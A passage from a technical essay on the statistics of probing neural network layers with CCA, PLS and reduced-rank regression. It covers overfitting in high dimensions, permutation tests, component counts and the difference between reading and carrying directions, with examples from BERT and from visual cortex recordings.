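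The correlation of 1 in the fourth row follows from geometry. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, because 2 + 2 is more than 3. Similarly, the columns of X and the columns of Y each span a subspace of the 999-dimensional space, and the two subspaces must share a direction if their dimensions add up to 1,000 or more. Some weighted sum of activations then exactly equals a weighted sum of targets. Two unrelated layers of 600 units each, compared on 1,000 inputs, would have at least 201 canonical correlations of exactly 1.

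If either table alone has at least as many columns as there are inputs, infinitely many pairs of directions reach a correlation of 1, as Lee (2016) points out in *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis*. Nothing in the data favors one of these pairs over another, so the pair the researcher sees depends on the software's convention.

Ten inputs per column, the ratio in the second row of the table, can be too few to show how many correlations are real. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, simulated two tables of 20 columns whose only true correlations were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, the other estimated correlations were so large that nobody could tell from the list that only three were real.

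Wachter's formula does not depend much on the data being normal. *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors* (Yang, 2020) proved that the largest correlation follows the same limiting law for other distributions if extreme values are rare enough. The formula depends more on the inputs being independent. Neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations and often similar labels, so 1,000 tokens from ten documents behave like a smaller number of independent inputs, and the chance fit is larger than the formula gives.

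### What overfitting does to a real relation

Usually there is some real relation, and the question is how well the fit recovers it. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, worked this out for tables that share one pair of correlated directions and are otherwise unrelated. The relation shows up only if the square of its true correlation exceeds

1/√((1/a − 1)(1/b − 1)).

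With 100 columns on each side and 1,000 inputs, the threshold for the squared correlation is 1/9, so the true correlation has to exceed 1/3. If it is weaker, the largest sample correlation stays at about 0.6, the same as with no relation. Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect, but have not proved, that the estimated scores are almost uncorrelated with the true ones below this threshold.

A stronger relation does stand out, but CCA overestimates its strength and gets its direction partly wrong. For a true correlation of 0.5, their formulas give a sample correlation of 0.65, and the estimated scores correlate at only 0.81 with the scores along the true direction. For a true correlation of 0.7, the figures are 0.77 and 0.94. More inputs reduce both errors. With 10,000, a true correlation of 0.5 gives a sample correlation of about 0.515, and the estimated scores correlate at 0.98 with the true ones.

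Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study the problem for both CCA and PLS in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*. They generated pairs of tables with known true directions and a known correlation, so they could measure the error of every estimate. They express sample size as samples per feature, counting the columns of both tables as features. Studies that relate brain measurements to behaviour typically have about five samples per feature.

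At small sample sizes, the in-sample correlations were too high. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the data and tests on the rest, gave correlations that were too low by a similar amount. The random target above showed the same pattern. Cross-validation fairly estimates how well the fitted directions predict, but those directions are worse than the true ones.

Helmer and colleagues found that, for a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature to have a 90% chance of detecting the relation and errors of at most 10% in its strength, weights, scores and loadings. At that ratio, a layer of 4,096 units and one target would need about 205,000 inputs. This is a rough extrapolation from much smaller tables, and stronger relations need far fewer inputs. But researchers who probe with only a few thousand inputs should not expect to recover individual weights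 accurately unless the relation is strong or they first reduce the number of columns.

Two large brain-imaging data sets show the effect of sample size. In both, Helmer and colleagues reduced the brain and behavioural measurements to 100 principal components each before applying CCA. In the Human Connectome Project, with 948 people, the weights from separate groups of people had little in common, although a permutation test found a significant association. In the UK Biobank, with 20,000 people, the weights were almost identical across groups, and the in-sample and cross-validated correlations both approached 0.5. Wachter's formula gives a chance correlation of 0.61 for the first data set and 0.14 for the second.

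Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, even though the studies had measured quite different things. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5, so the associations may be real, but we can infer little about their strength from the reported correlations.

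### A direction can be stable and wrong

McIntosh found that CCA becomes less reproducible when columns are strongly correlated, which seems to favour PLS. One test used survey responses to six strongly correlated questions about resilience and four about well-being. McIntosh repeatedly split a sample into two halves, fitted each half separately, and compared the resulting directions. The score was the average similarity divided by its standard deviation, and unrelated data scored between 1.3 and 1.6. With samples of 50 people, the first direction for the resilience questions scored 14.4 under PLS and 2.2 under CCA. PLS was still reproducible with 20 people.

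Helmer and colleagues found the same stability in PLS at small sample sizes. But because they knew the true directions, they could see that the PLS directions were far from the true ones. Two small samples often gave nearly the same wrong direction, which was close to the first principal component of the table.

This happens because, with one target, the first PLS direction is proportional to Xᵀy. If y is random, the typical size of its covariance with any direction in the layer is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. In the three-unit example, c had a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for a and b, so its chance covariance with y is typically ten times as large as theirs. Even if the target were pure noise, PLS would return something close to c in most samples, up to a change of sign. A real relation has to be strong enough, or the sample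 large enough, to outweigh these chance covariances.

The two studies are therefore consistent. McIntosh measured agreement between samples, while Helmer and colleagues also measured agreement with the truth. They also simulated different data. McIntosh's simulation with correlated columns placed the strongest relation along the first two principal components, so the pull of PLS towards those components brought it closer to the right answer. Helmer and colleagues chose the true directions at random, requiring only that they explain a reasonable share of the variance, and the same pull usually made the estimates worse.

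For a network, agreement between two PLS fits is therefore weak evidence if both directions are close to the layer's first principal component. An easy check is to compute the cosine of the angle between the PLS direction and that component, and to fit PLS to shuffled targets to see whether it returns the same direction. CCA has less of this bias, but its directions are unstable when there are few inputs. Helmer and colleagues report that RRR behaves similarly to CCA and PLS in their simulations, so using RRR does not avoid the problem.

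### Held-out data and a separate split for choices

Testing on held-out inputs removes the inflation because the method was not fitted to them, but the estimate still has sampling error. If a probe's predictions are unrelated to the target, their correlation on 200 independent test inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so values up to about 0.14 in either direction are consistent with chance.

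The error matters more when a researcher tries many settings. Suppose the network has 32 layers, none of them carries the property, and the researcher reports the layer with the highest correlation on those 200 inputs. If the layers' results were independent, that highest correlation would average about 0.14. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual average would be lower, but still above zero. Trying several numbers of components for each layer raises the expected maximum further.

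A separate split avoids this. With 1,000 inputs, a researcher might fit every probe on 600, use another 200 to choose the layer, the number of components and any penalty, and then test only the chosen probe on the last 200. If that leaves too few inputs for each purpose, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the inputs into, say, five parts and holds out each in turn for testing. Each time, the researcher makes all the choices afresh by cross-validating within the other four parts. Different rounds may choose different layers, and how much they disagree indicates how firmly the data support any one layer.

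Inputs in different splits also have to be independent. If tokens from one document, or recordings of one speaker, appear in both the fitting and the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the document or the speaker. All the data from one document or speaker should go into a single split.

### Fewer columns and smaller weights

The chance fit grows with the number of columns, so one remedy is to reduce the layer's dimension before fitting. With 1,000 inputs, keeping 50 principal components of the 4,096 units lowers the expected in-sample R² for a random target from 1 to about 0.05. But PCA may discard the directions that predict the target.

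Song and colleagues showed the effects of keeping too many or too few components, using 30 samples of two 20-column tables. Each table contained three signals that correlated with signals in the other table, and two stronger signals that did not. Keeping five components from each table gave roughly the right correlations. With more, CCA overestimated all of them, and with fewer it underestimated the real ones. They also proved that adding a component never lowers any estimated correlation, so a higher in-sample correlation is no reason to keep more components. A common rule is to keep enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 70%, but there's no reason this should give the right number for a particular property.

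A ridge penalty also reduces the chance fit but doesn't eliminate it, so the in-sample R² remains misleading. Choosing the penalty strength requires its own data split.

Sparse methods instead assume that only a few columns are involved in the relation. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, recast CCA as a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They proved that, if the true directions involve few columns, the estimates approach them even when the columns outnumber the inputs. The assumption can easily be false, as in the stock-market data that Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) analysed, where most of the weights were of similar size. It would also be false for a property that a network spreads over most of a layer's units, and a sparse method would then misleadingly locate the property in a small set of units.

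### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the chance fit for the data at hand, without Wachter's assumption of large tables. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input is paired with another input's targets, and runs the whole analysis again. Shuffling whole rows preserves the correlations among the targets. After, say, 999 shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffled results at least as good as the original, all divided by 1,000.

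Refitting after each shuffle is essential for any in-sample score. In the earlier example of two unrelated tables with 100 columns each and 1,000 inputs, CCA gives a correlation of about 0.6. If the researcher kept the fitted directions and only shuffled the pairing of their scores, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the original 0.6 would look like overwhelming evidence of a relationship. Refitting CCA after each shuffle gives correlations of about 0.6 every time, which shows that chance alone would produce the original result.

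Every step that uses the targets should likewise be repeated for each shuffle. If the researcher chose the best of 32 layers, each shuffled result should also be the best of 32 layers. PCA of the activations does not need repeating, since it gives the same components whatever the targets are. If the researcher chose the number of components by how well they predicted the targets, however, that choice should be repeated.

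Tuning a penalty separately for each shuffle can make the results harder to compare. *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations* (Senar, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same penalty can leave different numbers of nonzero weights in different shuffles, and that fits with more nonzero weights have higher in-sample correlations. The paper fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance and refits with that number for every shuffle. It also reports that using the held-out correlation as the test statistic, instead of the in-sample one, kept false positives under control.

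A small p-value shows that the tables are related, but the fitted direction may still be unreliable. In *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied CCA and PLS to measurements from more than 9,000 children. They related the thickness of 68 brain regions to 11 scales of behavioural problems and, separately, to 7 cognitive tests. Both relations were significant at p < 0.001, but the first component was consistently stable and reproducible only for cognition (canonical correlation 0.21), not for behavioural problems (0.13).

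Wachter's formula gives chance correlations of about 0.12 and 0.11 for tables of these sizes. The formula is only approximate for so few behavioural columns, but it suggests why the two components differed. With thousands of inputs, a permutation test can detect a relation that is barely stronger than the noise, and noise then strongly influences its direction. McIntosh found the same in simulated data with two true components. A third component was also significant in the permutation test under both methods, but its directions did not reproduce.

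### Testing PLS components

In September 2026, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki published two tests designed for PLS with a single target. To start either test, the researcher randomly splits the inputs into two halves, fits one PLS component on the first half, and records the correlation between its predictions and the target on the second. Repeating this with, say, 50 random splits gives 50 correlations. A Fisher transformation, z = arctanh(r), makes their distribution closer to normal.

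An ordinary t-test on these 50 values would treat them as independent, although any two random halves share many inputs. The first of the two tests therefore uses a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003. If S is the standard deviation of the J transformed correlations, and the fitting and test sets have n₁ and n₂ inputs, then

t = (mean of z) / (S √(1/J + n₂/n₁)).

For equal halves and 50 splits, the square root is about 1.01. Without the n₂/n₁ term, it would be 0.14, and t would be about seven times larger. On one set of near-infrared measurements with no real relation, the uncorrected test gave false positives 30% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, while the corrected test's rate stayed near 5%.

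The corrected test is still an approximation. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki advise using it only with at least 25 inputs and a stable rank of at least 3. The stable rank is the total variance of the standardised activations divided by the variance along their first principal component, so this component may hold at most a third of the variance. If one direction dominates the layer, every split returns nearly the same PLS direction and the correction no longer fits. They checked the rule on 25 simulated designs without any relation. It flagged every design where the test gave too many false positives at the 5% or 10% level, but missed some where the test was too cautious. They don't recommend the test for stricter levels such as 1%.

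When the rule fails, they recommend their permutation test. It keeps the 50 splits fixed, shuffles the targets, and recomputes the average transformed correlation, using the same shuffled targets in every split. The test is exact for any sample size if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. It is also fast. With one component, the held-out scores are a fixed linear function of the targets used for fitting, so the computer can work out that function once per split and apply it to every shuffle. With 20,000 or more columns, the test takes about as long as the t-test.

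To test further components, the researcher removes the first component from the activations and the target, as in the NIPALS algorithm, and repeats the test on what remains, stopping at the first component that fails. Because PLS fixes the order of the components, the researcher does not need to correct for the number of tests. Accepting any worthless component requires accepting the first worthless one tested, and the probability of that is at most 5% if each test is valid at the 5% level.

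Lenartowicz and Plisiecki proved this guarantee for a simpler version that splits the data once and uses only the fitting half to remove earlier components. For the version with repeated splits, the evidence comes from simulations that removed up to three components. If all the data are used to remove earlier components, the permutation test is also exact only for the first component.

They applied the sequence to ratings of how pleasant English words are, which they predicted from 300-dimensional word embeddings. The cross-validated R² rose only from 0.601 with two components to 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four, so standard rules for choosing the number of components stop at two. The third component nevertheless passed the t-test with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ and the fourth with about 10⁻¹¹, and all five components tested passed the single-split version. With more than 13,000 words,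 a researcher can be almost certain that a component improves prediction even when it adds less than 0.02 to R², and may still reasonably leave it out.

The tests have not been tried on linear probes of deep networks. The permutation test kept to its nominal level with a ridge probe on word embeddings and near-infrared data, so it should also suit those probes of deep networks if the inputs are independent. The t-test applies less widely. With a version of PCA that uses the targets, it rejected only 1–1.5% of the time when it should have rejected 5%, so it would miss real relations.

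Lenartowicz and Plisiecki stress that rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the subspace predicts the target better than chance. This means the property is decodable from the subspace, but the subspace may not be specific to that property, and a smaller p-value would not show whether it is.

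## Does a small number of components mean that the property occupies few dimensions?

Even if three components predict a property as well as the whole layer does, the network may represent that property in more than three dimensions, because other directions may contain the same information. The number of components also depends on the targets and the method.

### The targets limit the rank

The weight matrix in RRR has one column for each target, and the rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of columns. A single target such as birth year therefore always gives a single direction, whatever the layer encodes.

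Suppose a layer has ten units, one for each decade of the twentieth century. Each unit is 1 for people born in its decade and 0 for everyone else. This code occupies nine dimensions rather than ten, because the units always add up to 1. If we number the decades from 0 to 9 and weight each unit by its number, the weighted sum is the decade, so one direction predicts it perfectly. A layer with a single unit whose activation rises steadily from decade to decade would give the same result, so RRR with one target cannot distinguish the two layers.

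It can do so with more targets. If Y has ten columns, one for each decade, the fitted map has rank 9 for the first layer. It still has rank 1 for the second layer, because all ten predictions depend on the same unit. To claim that a property occupies few dimensions, a researcher therefore needs targets that could have revealed more. If Y has a column for each of a property's k categories, the highest possible rank is k − 1.

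In a simulation, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki chose three directions in a space of word embeddings, added up the scores along them with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, and used the noisy sum as the target. PLS learned to predict the target, but the subspace it found matched the three original directions poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.3. The target depends on the three directions only through their weighted sum, so it contains no information about them separately.

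With several targets, the rank can still mislead because it counts weak and strong directions equally. Wu and Pillow suggest also reporting the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances of the predictions along their principal directions. It is 1 if one direction accounts for all the predicted variance and equals the rank if every direction contributes equally. Suppose a map has rank 10, its first two directions each account for 47.5% of the predicted variance, and the other eight share the remaining 5% equally. Its participation ratio is about 2.2. This measure also depends on the scale of the targets. In the example with units a, b and c, it is 1.6 for the original targets and 1.8 after standardising them.

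### PLS components are not latent variables

PLS can extract many components for a single target, so the limit on rank does not apply. But the number of PLS components can be larger or smaller than the number of dimensions the property occupies.

Take a layer with two independent coordinates, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 1, and let the target be y = 0.5x₁ + x₂. The direction (0.5, 1) predicts y perfectly. PLS, however, starts from the covariances with the target, which are 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for x₁ and 1 × 1 = 1 for x₂. Its first direction is therefore (4.5, 1), which gives far too much weight to x₁. The score along it has variance 183.25 and covariance 21.25 with the target, and the target has variance 3.25, so

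R² = 21.25² / (183.25 × 3.25) ≈ 0.76.

PLS needs a second component to explain the remaining 24%, even though the target depends on only one direction.

To see where the second component comes from, write c for the vector of covariances with the target and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. In this notation, the first k components span the space of c, Σc and so on, up to the kth vector, known as a Krylov space. Here c is (4.5, 1) and Σc is (40.5, 1). Neither points in the right direction, but a combination of them does:

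(10/9)c − (1/9)Σc = (0.5, 1).

The same reasoning gives the number of components PLS needs for any layer. Along each of the layer's principal components, least squares divides the covariance with the target by the variance λ. PLS can only add up multiples of c, Σc, Σ²c and so on, where each multiplication by Σ multiplies the covariance along each axis by its λ. With k components, PLS therefore multiplies each covariance by a polynomial in λ of degree at most k − 1, which has to match 1/λ at the layer's variances. One component gives only a constant, and two give a straight line. In the example, the line 10/9 − λ/9 takes the required values, 1/9 at λ = 9 and 1 at λ = 1. With three different variances, PLS would need a parabola, and therefore three components.

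An exact fit thus takes as many components as there are distinct values of λ among the axes that covary with the target. *On the shrinkage behavior of partial least squares regression* proves that the Krylov space grows to this number of dimensions and then stops. The number depends on the layer's variances as much as on the property. If we divide x₁ by 3, the layer still contains the same information, but both coordinates have variance 1 and a single component predicts the target perfectly.

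The count can also be too low. In the layer with ten decade units, the code occupies nine dimensions, with the same variance in each if the decades are equally common. One PLS component is then enough to predict the decade perfectly.

Units in real layers are correlated and their principal components have very different variances, so PLS usually needs several components to predict one target. In the simulation with three directions, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found that the similarity between the PLS weights and the least-squares weights rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten. The later components improved the prediction by correcting the weights and did not reveal any further direction on which the target depended.

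A component with a clear theme may not be a separate aspect of the property. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki predicted the pleasantness of English words and rotated three components with varimax, the third separated words such as "industrial" and "storage" from words such as "blessings" and "compassion". They interpret this contrast as a correction, because the main direction gives predictions that are too high for emotional words and too low for technical ones. On this reading, the contrast is not a second kind of pleasantness.

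In practice, researchers choose the number of components by held-out fit, so the number also depends on the amount of noise. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026) explains that PLS with k components is the same as running k steps of conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations. Early steps mostly capture signal and later ones increasingly fit noise, so the prediction error can fall and then rise. The best k is therefore the step at which to stop, and it will often be larger with more data.

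### Looking for other copies

Suppose one unit holds the birth year exactly, and a second holds it with added noise whose variance is a tenth of the variance in birth years. Least squares gives all the weight to the first unit, so one direction predicts the birth year perfectly. But the second unit alone reaches an R² of 0.91, and the next layer might read the birth year only from that unit.

To look for such copies, a researcher can remove the fitted subspace and try again:

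1. Fit the probe and find its subspace.
2. Subtract from every input's activations the part that lies in the subspace.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left and test it on held-out inputs.
4. Repeat until the probe predicts no better than chance.

In this example, the second round finds the second unit.

But a successful second round doesn't prove that there is a separate copy. In the earlier example, where the coordinates have variances 9 and 1, the direction (0.5, 1) predicts the target perfectly. Removing it leaves the direction (1, −0.5), which still explains 53% of the target's variance, because x₁ contributes most of that variance and the subtraction removed only some of x₁. A new probe that is nearly as accurate as the original is better evidence for a copy than one that merely beats chance.

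The result also depends on which direction the researcher removes. The first PLS direction in this example, (4.5, 1), explains only 76% of the target, but removing it leaves nothing for a linear probe to find, because the remaining direction, (1, −4.5), has zero covariance with the target. The same is true for any single target, since every direction at right angles to the first PLS direction, c, is uncorrelated with the target. In the layer with two birth-year units, c gives both units equal weight, so removing it would eliminate both copies at once. Neither the number of rounds nor the number of PLS components is therefore a count of the dimensions that the property occupies.

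### Grammar in ELMo and BERT

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured dimensions in a way that avoids the limit set by the targets. They studied ELMo and BERT, two early language models whose layers have 1,024 and 768 units. For each d, they jointly trained a projection of the activations onto d dimensions and a small neural network that predicted the label from the projection. They reported the smallest d whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best for that layer.

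One task was to predict a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Another was to name the grammatical relation between two linked words. The hardest was to find which word in the sentence a given word depends on. Each task had a control version with arbitrary labels, such as a randomly chosen tag for each word in the vocabulary.

| Task | ELMo: dimensions | BERT: dimensions | ELMo control | BERT control |
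|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 5–6 | 4–10 | 256 | 26–256 |
| Type of relation | 3–5 | 5–6 | 256–512 | 24–256 |
| Which word it depends on | 11–21 | 13–20 | 13–23 | 7–12 |

With 45 tags, RRR could return a rank as high as 44. A flexible predictor may need far fewer dimensions, because a neural network could learn to tell apart 45 groups of words that sit at separate points along a single line. Hernandez and Andreas checked how much this mattered by replacing the network with a linear classifier restricted to the same number of dimensions. For parts of speech and types of relation, its accuracy was at most five points below that of a linear classifier using the whole layer. So the small numbers of dimensions do not depend much on using a nonlinear predictor.

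The controls show that the method does not find a small subspace for every set of labels. The control for the hardest task was an exception, which Hernandez and Andreas think is because it had only three possible labels and was too easy. A small d is also meaningless if the best accuracy is poor. In some layers of an untrained BERT, three dimensions were enough to predict the type of relation, but only because even the best probe was right about 12% of the time.

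A few dimensions can still involve many units. Hernandez and Andreas switched off BERT's units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt the probe's performance least. They had to keep more than half of the 768 units to preserve its accuracy on parts of speech. The search was greedy, so a smaller set may be enough.

Hernandez and Andreas found that three dimensions were enough for a probe to distinguish verb forms from one another and from other words. When they removed these dimensions from BERT's final layer, the model became worse at choosing a verb form that agreed with its subject. But in sentences with a missing verb, it still gave verbs a total probability of 0.50, compared with 0.54 before.

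For comparison, they used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. It trains a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. This lowered the probability of verbs to 0.38, while the probability of nouns in noun positions fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. The three dimensions were therefore enough for a probe, but other directions also carried verb information that affected the model's predictions.

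### Hierarchies in newer language models

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found much larger numbers. They studied relations such as "Osaka is part of Japan" in four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics.

For each type of relation, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map, rather than using RRR or PLS. The map goes from the hidden state of the narrower concept to the hidden state of the broader one in a later layer, and its matrix is the average, over eight examples, of the derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one. They then inverted the map, keeping only its k strongest directions, and applied the inverse to the hidden states of each broader concept. This gave one vector for each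 broader concept, such as "part of Japan" or "part of Germany". To classify a new place, they chose the vector whose inner product with the place's hidden state was largest. They also checked whether adding one vector and subtracting another changed the model's answer.

Sakata and colleagues report that performance on the two tests peaked at about 150–250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They selected k values of 128, 160, 192 and 256, about 4–5% of each model's hidden size. They conclude that the models encode hierarchies in a relatively low-dimensional subspace.

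However, k is the rank of the inverse map, which can be much larger than the number of directions needed to tell the broader concepts apart. The classifier compares a person's hidden state with one vector for each broader concept. The hierarchy of people has only 35 categories at the level of "soccer player", so the classifier uses at most 35 directions there, whatever the value of k. The inversion also divides by the strength of each direction, so including weak directions amplifies any errors in the matrix, which is estimated from eight examples. The best k therefore probably depends partly on the quality of the estimate.

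All the hierarchies together may occupy considerably more dimensions than the figure for any one of them. Subspaces for different kinds of hierarchy overlapped less than subspaces for the same kind. Vectors derived from one kind often classified another fairly well, but they were much less effective at changing the model's answers about the other kind.

### Communication subspaces

Neuroscientists also use RRR to count dimensions, but they explain more clearly what the count leaves out. Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, simultaneously recorded neurons in V1 and V2, two connected areas of the visual cortex, and used RRR to predict V2 activity from V1 activity. The directions of V1 activity that the fitted map uses are the communication subspace, and the directions at right angles to it are private dimensions.

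According to Wu and Pillow, Semedo and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and chose the smallest rank whose performance was within one standard error of the best average. This rule gives a more stable answer across splits of the data than choosing the best-performing rank, since the performance curve is often nearly flat around its maximum. It also tends to give a lower count, because it drops directions that improve the prediction only a little. The estimation method also affects the rank. In Wu and Pillow's analysis of one of these recordings, a ridge penalty raised the best rank from 4 to 7.

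That recording had only 37 V2 neurons, so the rank could not have exceeded 37. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* describes a comparison that controls for this limit, which earlier work on the same areas also used. The researchers drew two separate samples of 37 neurons from V1 and related the first sample to both the second sample and the V2 neurons. Both comparisons had 37 target neurons, so a difference in rank between them could not come from the number of target neurons.

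The private dimensions may contain most of an area's activity. *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), a thesis on the same two areas, reports that V2 activity was related to a small set of V1 activity patterns, which differed from the largest shared fluctuations among V1 neurons. Someone who took the rank of the map as the dimensionality of V1 would miss those fluctuations. A dimension that is private with respect to V2 may also matter to another area, or to V2 neurons that the electrodes did not reach.

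Wu and Pillow propose an index of how closely the communication subspace aligns with the source area's main activity. It compares the variance that the map transmits with the most and the least it could transmit if we rotated its input directions. The index is 1 if the map uses the directions with the most variance and 0 if it uses those with the least. For the two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, the direction (0.5, 1) transmits a variance of 3.25. Rotation could raise this to 11.25 or lower it to 1.25, so the index is (3.25 − 1.25) / (11.25 − 1.25) = 0.2. The target depends on only one direction, but most of the layer's variance lies outside that direction.

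The choice of inputs can make the rank smaller still. Semedo and colleagues showed the animals striped patterns at different angles and fitted a separate map for each angle. They first subtracted the average response at each moment, so the maps describe fluctuations around that average and not the response to the pattern itself. Wu and Pillow point out that communication can be low-dimensional in every condition but high-dimensional overall. If each of eight angles used its own plane in V1, every separate analysis would give a rank of 2, while the eight planes together could span 16 dimensions.

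## With unlimited data, would the fitted subspace be the one that carries the property?

As the data grows, chance fits disappear and each method converges to one subspace. Whether that subspace carries the property depends on how the activations and targets came to be related, which more data cannot change.

### A favourable case

There is a set of assumptions under which CCA finds what the researcher is looking for. Bach and Jordan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, suppose that a hidden variable z generates both tables. It has d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. If x is the row of activations for one input and y is its row of targets, both centred on zero, then

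x = W₁z + noise in the activations,
y = W₂z + noise in the targets.

Each column of W₁ gives the change in every unit when one coordinate of z rises by 1. All the variables are normally distributed. The noise may be correlated across units and across targets, but the noise in the activations is independent of the noise in the targets.

Bach and Jordan prove that fitting this model by maximum likelihood leads to the canonical directions. If the columns of U are the first d canonical directions for the activations, the posterior mean of z, which is its average over all inputs with activations x, is

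E(z | x) = MᵀUᵀx,

where M is a d × d matrix. M is invertible if the d canonical correlations are above zero, so the CCA scores Uᵀx give the best estimate of the hidden variable up to an invertible change of axes.

With unlimited data, CCA and RRR both recover the subspace used to estimate z, provided that there are at least d targets and they depend on z in d independent ways. Under the model, the posterior mean of z is W₁ᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the columns of Σ⁻¹W₁ span this subspace. The activations and targets are related only through z, so their covariance is W₁W₂ᵀ and the least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹W₁W₂ᵀ. Every column of these weights is therefore a combination of the columns of Σ⁻¹W₁.

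Even here, the canonical correlation depends on the noise in the targets as well as on how much of z the layer holds. With one hidden coordinate, the squared correlation is the share of z's variance that the activations determine times the share that the targets determine. A correlation of 0.6 could mean that the targets are exact and the activations determine 36% of z's variance, or that the activations determine z almost completely and the targets are noisy. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know from another source how accurate the targets are.

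### When the assumptions fail

Normality matters least, because without it the same formula still gives the best linear estimate of z, though that estimate may differ from the posterior mean. Linearity matters more. Suppose a unit responds to the distance between a person's birth year and 1900. If the birth years are spread symmetrically around 1900, the unit's correlation with birth year is zero and CCA does not detect the relationship.

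The assumption most likely to fail in probing is that the two kinds of noise are independent. It rules out any second cause that affects both the activations and the labels. Suppose a researcher wants to find the direction for how favourable a film review is and uses the reviewers' ratings as labels. Longer reviews happen to come with higher ratings, so that

rating = favourability + 0.5 × length,

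where favourability and length are uncorrelated and have variance 1. One unit carries favourability and another carries length. The best direction is then (1, 0.5), which predicts the rating perfectly, but a fifth of the variance of its score comes from length. A million more reviews would not change this. If the layer carried only length, the probe would still reach an R² of 0.2 on new reviews.

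A good fit is no evidence that one property generated both tables, because z is whatever the two tables share. One of Bach and Jordan's proofs uses the fact that any joint covariance matrix fits the form of their model if the part linking the two tables has rank d. They also describe a different model that leads to the same canonical directions, in which each table depends on its own noisy copy of a shared variable.

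The result also depends on which targets the researcher includes. Wang and colleagues warn that adding or removing a single variable in one table can change the CCA solution considerably. In the example, adding length as a second target would raise the rank to 2 and let the researcher separate the two directions. If a cause is unmeasured, the researcher may have to choose inputs on which it does not vary, such as reviews of equal length.

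### Reading a property and carrying it

Even when all the assumptions hold, the directions that read a property usually differ from the directions that carry it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels, which we can treat as two units in a layer:

unit 1 = signal + nuisance,
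unit 2 = nuisance.

Suppose the signal has variance 1, the nuisance has variance 9 and the two are uncorrelated. Unit 1 alone predicts the signal with an R² of 0.1, because the nuisance makes up most of its variance. Subtracting unit 2 removes the nuisance, so regression and CCA both give the weights (1, −1) and an R² of 1. The weights are equal in size, although unit 2 contains no signal.

The covariances of the two units with the signal are 1 and 0, so the first PLS direction is (1, 0). It predicts the signal poorly but identifies the unit that carries it. Adding a second component raises the R² to 1 and changes the combined weights to (1, −1), which is the direction for reading out the signal.

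The difference matters if someone changes the activations. The signal is unit 1 minus unit 2, and the nuisance is the value of unit 2. Adding e along (1, −1) raises unit 1 by e and lowers unit 2 by e, so the signal rises by 2e and the nuisance falls by e. Adding e along (1, 0) raises the signal by e and leaves the nuisance unchanged. An intervention along a probe's weights can therefore change a variable that the probe was built to ignore.

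Haufe and colleagues call the reading weights a filter and the carrying direction a pattern. To convert one into the other, they look for the matrix A that best reconstructs the activations from the scores ŝ = Uᵀx:

x = Aŝ + remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the scores. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging over inputs gives ΣU = AΣ_ŝ, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the scores. Hence

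A = ΣUΣ_ŝ⁻¹.

In the example, the rows of Σ are (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the score has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). With a single target, the pattern is proportional to the vector of CCA loadings, so it always matches the first PLS direction.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of W₁ in Bach and Jordan's model has the same form, ΣUM. The canonical directions U are used to estimate the hidden variable from the activations, and the columns of ΣU span the subspace along which the hidden variable changes the activations. With unlimited data, the first d singular vectors of the cross-covariance matrix W₁W₂ᵀ also span the subspace of ΣU, so the SVD version of PLS finds it directly. U and ΣU span the same subspace if the activations have equal variance in every direction, but this is rarely true of layers.

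A unit without any signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the mean of channel 1, whose correlation with the class is 0.83. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 to cancel the noise. The classifier's output then has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

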